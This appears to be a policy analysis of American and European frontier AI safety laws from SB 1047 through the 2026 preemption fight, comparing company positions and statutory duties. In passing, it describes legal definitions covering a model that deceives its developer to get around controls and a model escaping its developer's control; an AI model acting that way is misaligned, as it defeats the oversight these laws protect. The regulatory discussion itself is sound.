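On the same day, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks were a national security matter, that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce staff. It preferred federal policy to a "patchwork of state laws" and warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, though it supported the bill's aim of developing and deploying frontier systems safely.

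Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. He was nearly right, because Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing safety protocols but not to the protocols themselves.

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Microsoft also sent a long letter, but the article doesn't quote it.

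Meta's main concern was its practice of publishing model weights so that others can download and adapt its models. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that in June Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of a mandate to meet standards that did not exist. He was partly right about the standards, though Meta had promised in Seoul a month earlier to set its own.

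xAI owner Elon Musk cautiously supported the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). xAI had not signed the White House pledges, and its later safety framework was among the weaker ones, so a company's position on a bill is a poor guide to how careful the company is about safety.

The Markup found that the large companies said little about the whistleblower protections. Existing law mainly protected staff who reported illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried AI researchers were legal. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, said the bill would have prevented or exposed a 2022 incident in which Microsoft gave users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. This is doubtful. Wiener wrote in July 2024 that no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations, so the bill's duties on developers would probably not have applied,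 and its staff protections covered smaller models only if they posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### What trade associations said

The trade associations generally used stronger language than the companies. An association's letter can't show what any particular member thought, because some members may dislike the position it takes.

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against the bill. In September, CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom to veto it, objecting to "unrealistic guarantees" and to liability "regardless of culpability". This complaint fitted the February version better, since the safety determination in that version came close to a guarantee. Several provisions of the final bill required "reasonable care", and a court would consider the quality of a developer's protocol and how faithfully the developer had followed it when deciding whether it had met that standard.

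NetChoice (2024), an association of internet companies, dismissed the harms as "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published frameworks to prepare for dangers of this kind. Two other technology associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), called AI safety a critical issue but wanted developers to continue their voluntary work with the federal AI Safety Institute.

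The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and many start-ups, focused on open models. It argued that companies have little or no control over a model once somebody has downloaded it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

### Would it have hurt start-ups?

Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that vague language in the bill could "kill California tech". Wiener answered that the bill did not cover start-ups, because few of them could spend $100 million training one model. He had added that cost threshold partly to protect them.

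The threshold largely answers the objection about direct costs. A start-up that spent $2 million fine-tuning a covered model would not have become its developer, and the agency that updated the computing thresholds could not have lowered the $100 million minimum. Falling prices would also have relaxed the rule. If the price of computing halved from the level at which $100 million bought 10^26 operations, a model would need more than 2 × 10^26 operations to meet the $100 million minimum. A few young companies do spend $100 million, but they can reasonably be called frontier developers.

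Founders also claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, and the final bill dropped the perjury clause. The concern that the bill could hurt start-ups indirectly was harder to dismiss, because many of them build on free models from companies such as Meta.

### Would it have ended open models?

One fear was that the bill would require developers to be able to shut down copies of their models that other people had downloaded. Wiener said he had never intended this and amended the text to make that clear. The final bill applied the requirement only to models under the developer's control.

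Liability was a better reason to worry. Suppose Alder spends $150 million on a covered model and publishes its weights. Someone spends $50,000 removing the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, then uses it to develop a pathogen. Because the modification cost less than $10 million, Alder is still the responsible developer. The bill required Alder to test for this kind of modification before release and to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from modified copies. If the tests showed an unreasonable risk, Alder could not publish the weights. It might be allowed to sell access through its own servers, where it could block dangerous requests.

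The bill was therefore stricter in practice on open releases of dangerous models, although its wording treated open and closed releases alike. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which supported the aim of responsible development, also warned of harm to the open-source community. But a developer could still have published any model below the thresholds, and any larger one that passed its tests. Wiener pointed out that developers of any size could already be sued under ordinary liability law if their models contributed to harm.

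### Was a state the wrong level?

OpenAI's case for federal regulation was reasonable in principle, because pathogens and cyberattacks cross state borders and the federal government has more of the relevant expertise. Wiener replied that Congress had passed almost no major technology legislation for decades, and that California had acted on data privacy and net neutrality when Congress did not. Anthropic agreed that, in theory, the federal government might be best placed to handle such risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

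The bill also required developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. Its requirements did not apply where federal law overrode them or where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

The warning that companies would leave was weaker. The bill applied to developers doing business in California wherever they were based, so it would still have covered a company that moved to Texas. A company could have avoided the bill by withholding its models from Californians, as Lofgren feared, but it would have lost a very large market. Altman made a similar threat to the European Union in 2023 and withdrew it within days.

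In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected the argument that California had no role. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### Model size or use

Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it used cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

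In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had found the bill both too weak and too strong. The two criticisms are not equally strong, but they are compatible, because a poor measure of danger can miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones.

The criticism about basic functions is the weaker of the two. The bill placed its main duties on whoever trained the model, so a shop that used a large model to answer customers' questions would not have had those duties. Rules for particular uses also don't deal well with the harms the bill addressed. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot, without working in a hospital or a power station. Other bills that year covered uses such as political deepfakes, and Newsom said he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the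 previous month.

Newsom's objection that the bill left out small models is stronger. Wiener defended the computing threshold as a simple way to exempt models that evidence showed were not dangerous, and he expected the state to update it. But the agency could not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train, even with strong evidence of the danger. That minimum was also the main protection for start-ups, so Wiener could not have met Newsom's objection without adding to theirs.

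Newsom asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, but did not propose a different threshold. He turned to a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and start-up founder who had vocally opposed the bill (Fortune, 2024). The group's work led to a successor bill, SB 53, in 2025.

### Objections that an amendment could meet

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they favoured regulation. Anthropic gave Wiener a list of changes that could win its support, but OpenAI objected to California regulating frontier models at all, which no amendment to a state bill could fix.

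OpenAI's preference for federal law would be more convincing if it had backed a federal bill with comparable duties. In its letter, OpenAI supported three bills in Congress. It said that one would give congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would strengthen the country's AI workforce and teach people about the technology. It did not mention the licensing agency that Altman had requested fifteen months earlier. OpenAI may have believed that a federal licence was right and a state safety law wrong, but that position did not commit it to any binding rule then proposed.

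Anthropic's conduct was more constructive, though it also had limits. It had promised to support the bill only if Wiener accepted every amendment, and it kept to that condition. Wiener gave up the Frontier Model Division and most penalties that could apply before harm occurred, and in return Anthropic gave the bill a favourable but uncertain assessment.

His concessions won over few opponents. Four days after the committee amended the bill, members of Congress who had opposed it wrote in a letter that it had improved but still had "substantial problems" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). OpenAI's letter came two days later. CalChamber told Newsom that there was "no fixing this bill", which gave legislators little reason to weaken the next one in the hope of winning CalChamber's support.

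## 2025: disclosure laws in the states and the European code of practice

The working group of researchers that Newsom turned to after vetoing SB 1047 published its final report in June 2025. Supporters of the next bill, quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), summed up the report as "trust but verify". The report recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that they report serious incidents, and that the law protect staff who raise concerns.

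Disclosure laws suited legislators for several reasons. Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and developers' reports would provide some. A disclosure law also avoided Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047, because it gave the state no safety standards to enforce. And a company that promotes its safety policy can't easily argue that it shouldn't have to publish one.

These reasons explain why liability disappeared from the bills, but not why audits did. The working group favoured independent checks, and MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* quotes its view that "transparency and independent risk assessment are essential". California and New York both removed audits from their bills anyway, although California's would not have started until 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of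 California's audits among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

### California's SB 53

Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, also wrote SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates. A large developer has to:

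- publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and manages the risks of models it uses internally;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part;
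- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report them internally, and not punish them for going to the authorities.

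The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

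The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. Each penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company in the "large" class. The penalty clause covers only large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue must still report incidents and publish a short notice with each model, but the Act sets no fine if it doesn't.

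The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. One category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers, hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, its developer would have to report the break-in only if it fell into this category.

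Wiener made concessions to get the bill passed. According to the Assembly committee, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, removed contractors from the staff protections, and stopped assessments of internal use from being made public. Newsom accepted the same 10^26 threshold that he had criticised in SB 1047. His two decisions can be reconciled, because a crude measure of danger does less harm when it triggers a duty to publish than when it triggers a ban.

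The threshold will also cover more companies over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now. Small firms will then depend mainly on the revenue test to spare them.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, objected to a $100 million compute-cost threshold that the final bill did not contain, and to burdens on start-ups, which the bill mostly exempted. Its concern that public reports could reveal weaknesses to attackers was more serious. The law lets developers redact reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, which addresses most of that concern but also gives companies some room to hide embarrassing information.

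### How New York's RAISE Act shrank

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because it banned developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

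The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) with its replacement, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
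| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Developers may not deploy them | No ban |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Critical harm, or events such as stolen weights or failed controls that show an increased risk of it | Mostly events that cause death or injury, as in California |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Attorney General may seek them | No such provision |

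The original Act counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, apart from uses such as training and evaluation. Its ban on deploying dangerous models would therefore have covered an unreleased model that a lab used for its own work. Under the amended Act, the lab sends the regulator a summary of any risk assessment it has made. Hochul kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but the amended Act defines an incident more narrowly, so developers have much less to report.

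Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Legislators had already removed an annual audit and a section on whistleblowers before the bill passed in June, though Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists both among Hochul's cuts. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, explained that existing labour law covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

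The amended Act goes beyond California's in a few ways. An office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on large developers, will enforce it and can add reporting requirements. From 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than the licence Altman requested in 2023, because the statement lists only names, addresses, major owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file it faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees it owes.

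### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. It largely copies the California and New York laws but adds an annual independent audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

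| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Its own staff protections | Yes | No | Yes |

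Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. These rules matter because the company chooses and pays its auditor. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, from the local outlet Rewind 93.5, reports that legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others. They also added protection for proprietary information, delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028, and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law.

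An auditor in Illinois will check whether a company follows its own safety policy, so a company with modest promises can pass easily. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that frontier companies did not expect the law to be onerous, but judged it meaningfully stronger than its predecessors. Even an audit of weak promises gives regulators a second opinion on facts that only the company could see before, and makes a false claim of compliance much riskier.

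### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which OpenAI had lobbied to soften in 2022, puts duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. About three weeks earlier, the European Commission had published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that offers companies a recognised way to show they comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

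The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter promises to write a safety framework and to examine at least four dangers: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model, and usually bring in independent evaluators. Before release, it must send a report on the model to the AI Office, which supervises these duties within the Commission. It must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

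The company also promises to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable, which none of the three state laws requires. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it does in a voluntary framework, but the AI Office receives the company's reasoning and can challenge it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint had some basis, because the Act covers the duties for systemic risk in a few short paragraphs and the code expands them to dozens of pages. But the extra detail should reduce legal uncertainty for most companies by showing them what the regulator expects, and Meta has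 to meet the same duties without that guidance.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers for breaking these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require providers to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw models from the European market. It can also fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European maximum is therefore at least €15 million, roughly fifteen times California's fixed maximum for one violation, and it rises with turnover above €500 million. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. By early December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, which is little time to build a case against a frontier lab.

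### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI used its promise to sign the European code in an argument about California's rules. On 11 August 2025, while legislators were still amending SB 53, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane, sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or a similar framework, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had an agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The letter doesn't name SB 53, but the bill was plainly its target.

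Lehane argued that duplicate rules would slow American companies while Chinese rivals ignored them. He also said national bodies could run tests that need security expertise, which "a state simply cannot do". He urged California not to create an AI version of its environmental review law, which many people blame for delaying construction, and to spare small developers. OpenAI's web summary of the letter, *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, says, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

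Critics called the letter misleading, and several of their objections are sound:

- Signing a code is different from following it. Under Lehane's proposal, a company could break its European promises and still count as compliant in California, which would have no power to enforce them.
- OpenAI's agreement with CAISI was voluntary. The company could leave it, and CAISI could not stop a release if its tests went badly.
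- The code requires companies to publish summaries only where this is necessary to deal with systemic risk, while SB 53 requires publication in every case.
- SB 53 did not ask California to test any models, so the state's lack of expertise in testing was beside the point. It also placed its main duties on large companies.

The concern about duplicate paperwork was fair, and the final law addresses it for incident reports. California may accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. If a developer chooses this route and then breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. Lehane's proposal contained no such condition.

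OpenAI later changed its position and adopted a policy it called "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws become the basis for a national standard (CX Today, *OpenAI's Push on Regulation*). By August 2026, OpenAI was seeking stricter duties in California, and a critic told Fortune (2026) that the cost of staff, monitoring and internal policies would create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Fortune notes that OpenAI had made a similar argument about smaller companies a year earlier.

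### Where the companies stood

The table combines the companies' statements with those of associations that represent them. For the 2025 state bills, it relies partly on a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | European code | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked for another way to comply, 11 August 2025; no stated position on the bill | No position listed | Signed in full, 2025 | Endorsed by May 2026 |
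| Anthropic | Endorsed, 8 September 2025 | A co-founder voiced concerns, mid-2025 | Signed in full, 2025 | Endorsed by May 2026; also sought changes |
| Google | Opposed through TechNet, September 2025 | Opposed through an association, 2025 | Signed in full, 2025 | No position reported |
| Meta | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed, September 2025 | Opposed through several associations, 2025 | Refused, July 2025 | No position reported |
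| Microsoft | Opposed through the Business Software Alliance, September 2025 | Belongs to Tech:NYC, which opposed the bill in 2025 | Signed in full, 2025 | No position reported |
| xAI | No public position | No public position | Signed the safety chapter only, 2025 | No position reported |
| Trade associations | Chamber of Progress opposed; CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed unless amended, September 2025 | CCIA asked for a veto, mid-2025 | CCIA's European office called the burden disproportionate, July 2025 | American Innovators Network and others opposed, May 2026 |

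Anthropic was the only one of the six to endorse SB 53 before it passed. Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", almost the same phrase OpenAI had used against SB 1047. But Anthropic backed the state bill because it concluded that AI would advance before the federal government acted.

Anthropic was less helpful in New York. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* quotes Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, as calling the bill a "real risk to smaller companies". This is hard to accept, because the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Clark's other complaint, that some definitions were too broad or unclear, resembles the reason Hochul later gave. Transformer also reports Bores's claim that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was calling New York's members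 of Congress to get them to speak out against the bill.

The European signatures are weaker evidence of support for regulation than they may appear. Companies had to obey the AI Act whether or not they signed, so signing was partly a way to reduce their legal risk. By contrast, a company that opposed a state bill had a real chance of avoiding the bill's requirements. Technology companies and investors were also campaigning at the time for a federal law or order to override state AI rules.

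### Did the laws only codify what companies already did?

Critics often say that companies accept only laws that require what they already do. SB 53's own sponsors provided some evidence for this in a letter quoted in the Senate analysis, calling the bill's requirements for large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The Act also states that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice.

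This is largely right for the two most visible duties. All six companies in the table had published a safety framework before Newsom signed the bill, and most leading labs also published reports with their new models. These duties mainly affected companies that had been doing less, such as xAI.

Other duties had little precedent:

- **Penalties for breaking a framework.** A company could previously ignore its framework at no legal cost. The fine is small, but a finding by the Attorney General could also harm the company with customers and investors.
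- **Incident reports.** The new laws add a recipient and a deadline to the general promise that companies made at the White House.
- **Internal use.** Companies had no regular practice of sending a state government their assessments of unreleased models.
- **Staff protections.** OpenAI's old exit agreements discouraged criticism. SB 53 bars contracts that stop staff working on these risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities.
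- **Audits.** None of the leading labs had an outside body check its whole framework every year under rules that it did not write.

The criticism is therefore too strong as a description of the duties. The record better supports a narrower criticism, that companies in America accepted laws that let them decide how safe to be. RAISE lost the rules that could have overruled a company's judgement, above all the ban on unreasonable risk. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois audits, which check whether a company keeps its own promises. The European code is a partial exception, because its signatories accept a regulator that can question their judgement and withdraw a model.

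Legislators also wrote these bills with the companies' objections in mind. They may have copied existing practice because that was the most they could pass after the veto of SB 1047, so the match between law and practice doesn't prove that a company would have rejected anything stricter. Anthropic, for example, had judged that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

A law that codifies existing practice can still make that practice harder to abandon. If a lab weakens its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, but the law doesn't let the state reject the change.

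### One framework for the law and another for the company

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. Gallagher criticised it as thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy.

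Suppose Alder's voluntary policy promises that outsiders will test every new model, while its legal framework says only that it uses outside testers "where appropriate". If Alder then releases a model that no outsider has tested, it has broken its policy but probably not its framework, so the state probably can't fine it for breaking the framework.

SB 53 does apply to the voluntary document in one respect. It bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they concern the framework the law requires. If Alder falsely told the public that it had followed its policy, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. Alder could avoid the penalty by showing that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, or by making no statement at all.

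A company could reply that having two documents lets it promise more. If the state could fine it for missing any published goal, its lawyers would remove the ambitious ones, and the public would lose a useful account of what the company was trying to do. This is a reasonable defence of keeping a second document, but it doesn't justify leaving safeguards out of the first when the company is already sure it can deliver them.

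Andrew Gounardes, the New York senator who sponsored RAISE, proposed a more direct remedy on 15 May 2026. His bill, another *Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would require the state's new AI office to set minimum standards for large developers' frameworks by July 2028. A company could still keep two documents, but the legal one would have to meet those standards.

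## 2025–2026: the campaign to override state laws, and election spending

Gounardes's minimum standards would have no effect if Congress stopped New York from enforcing them. Since 2025, the Trump administration, Republican leaders in Congress and much of the technology industry have tried to restrict state regulation of AI. Congress has not passed any of their proposals. Both sides spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections.

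### Floors, ceilings and freezes

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress often specifies which state rules a law overrides. If it doesn't, a court may still find a conflict, for example because a company can't obey both laws. A federal agency can also override state law, but only with powers Congress has given it.

A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, while a federal ceiling does not. Suppose Congress told labs to report serious incidents within 10 days. California usually allows 15 days, and New York will allow 72 hours. If the federal rule were a floor, a lab would have 10 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If it were a ceiling, the lab would have 10 days in both. Under a moratorium, or freeze, neither state could enforce its deadline, and Congress would not have to set a federal one.

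It can be hard to tell which of two laws is stricter. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is short, but its amended law mostly covers incidents that cause death or injury. If the federal rule also covered stolen model weights, New York's law would be stricter about timing but narrower in coverage. A court could compare the laws one duty at a time and keep the stricter version of each, but Congress would have to write the federal minimum to allow that.

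### The attempts so far

| Attempt | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill, summer 2025 | Take funding from states that enforced AI laws during the next ten years | Defeated in the Senate, 99–1 |
| Second attempt to add preemption to an unrelated bill, late 2025 | Block state AI laws | Failed |
| Executive Order 14365, 11 December 2025 | Sue states over their AI laws and withhold some broadband grants | In force, but has not overturned a state law in court |
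| White House framework, 20 March 2026 | Ask Congress to stop states from regulating AI development | A recommendation with no legal force |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, 4 June 2026 | Freeze state rules on AI development for three years and add federal duties | Replaced by a narrower bill, which Trahan is rewriting |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, 1 July 2026 | Declare that some state laws already conflict with federal regulation | Still a proposal |

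Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed the Senate's version of the moratorium, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored the amendment that removed it. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Butler (2025) counts the removal as a defeat for the AI companies but expects them to try again. Butler opposes preemption and directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. That September, Cruz said his idea was "not at all dead", and the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium would not necessarily reject every kind of preemption.

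After the second attempt failed in Congress, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days. The task force started in January 2026, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that the Commerce Department's list had stalled, along with work the order required from two other agencies.

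The order can't cancel a state law by itself, and the FTC's power to do so is doubtful. When the FTC proposed its policy statement, EPIC replied that Congress had never given the agency this authority. The administration can still pressure states through lawsuits and grants. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based on notices. The suits may have contributed to that decision, but they did not establish that federal law overrides state AI laws.

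In its March 2026 framework, the White House proposed the same policy to Congress. The framework would let states enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, decide where data centres go, and choose what AI their own agencies buy. But states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate developers, so they would be among the first laws overridden.

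In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more serious offer. Their 269-page draft would have imposed a three-year freeze on state rules about how companies build AI, but it also contained binding rules for the largest developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), a developer would have to publish a safety framework, disclose its risk assessments before releasing a model, and hire a licensed independent auditor every six months. It could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee the rules, with $300 million over three years.

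The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan proposed changing its preemption clause to set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

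### Would one national rule be better?

Supporters of preemption argue that a company operating nationwide can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. At a debate on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do so. He also warned that states may define AI products differently, and that small firms may withdraw from states where compliance costs too much (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

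His example describes a real problem that SB 53 doesn't have. Complying with the California, New York and Illinois laws takes more work than complying with one, but no state forbids what another requires. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets the usual deadlines in all three states. It can also write one framework that covers all three laws and pay for the yearly audit that only Illinois requires.

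The point about small firms doesn't fit SB 53 well either, because its revenue threshold exempts them from the main duties. For large developers, complying probably costs little compared with training a frontier model. The argument would be stronger if twenty more states passed their own versions with different definitions. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) reports that Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, told a panel in May that waiting makes preemption harder because the state laws differ.

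Opponents point out that Congress has no comparable law to replace SB 53. If the 2025 moratorium had passed and California had complied, a lab could have stopped publishing its framework or reporting incidents to the state without breaking any equivalent federal rule. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said in the December debate that states had acted because Congress hadn't. He wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but opposes freezing state powers for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

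This objection is decisive against a bare moratorium but much weaker against the June draft. The draft used SB 53's revenue threshold and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk, and added the audits that California had dropped. Its penalties were also higher, at up to $30 million for a violation that lasted 30 days, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. A Californian worried about frontier models might reasonably have accepted the trade.

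They would have been taking a risk, though. The federal duties and the freeze were both due to expire after three years, and until then states couldn't have tightened their rules if the federal ones proved inadequate. New York, for instance, couldn't have set the minimum standards for developers' frameworks that Gounardes proposes. A federal law that imposed the same duties but let states go further would remove this risk, though it would mean some duplicated paperwork.

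### What the labs wanted

In March 2025, when the White House was seeking advice on its AI policy, OpenAI and Google asked it for federal preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and get relief from state laws in return. It made a similar offer to California that August. OpenAI later adopted a policy of "reverse federalism", under which it still wanted an eventual national standard but no longer wanted states to wait for one.

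Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium. In June 2025, Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that AI was advancing too quickly for it, and asked for a federal transparency law. In February 2026, the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). By November 2026, Amodei's condition for a federal law was that it mainly set minimum standards.

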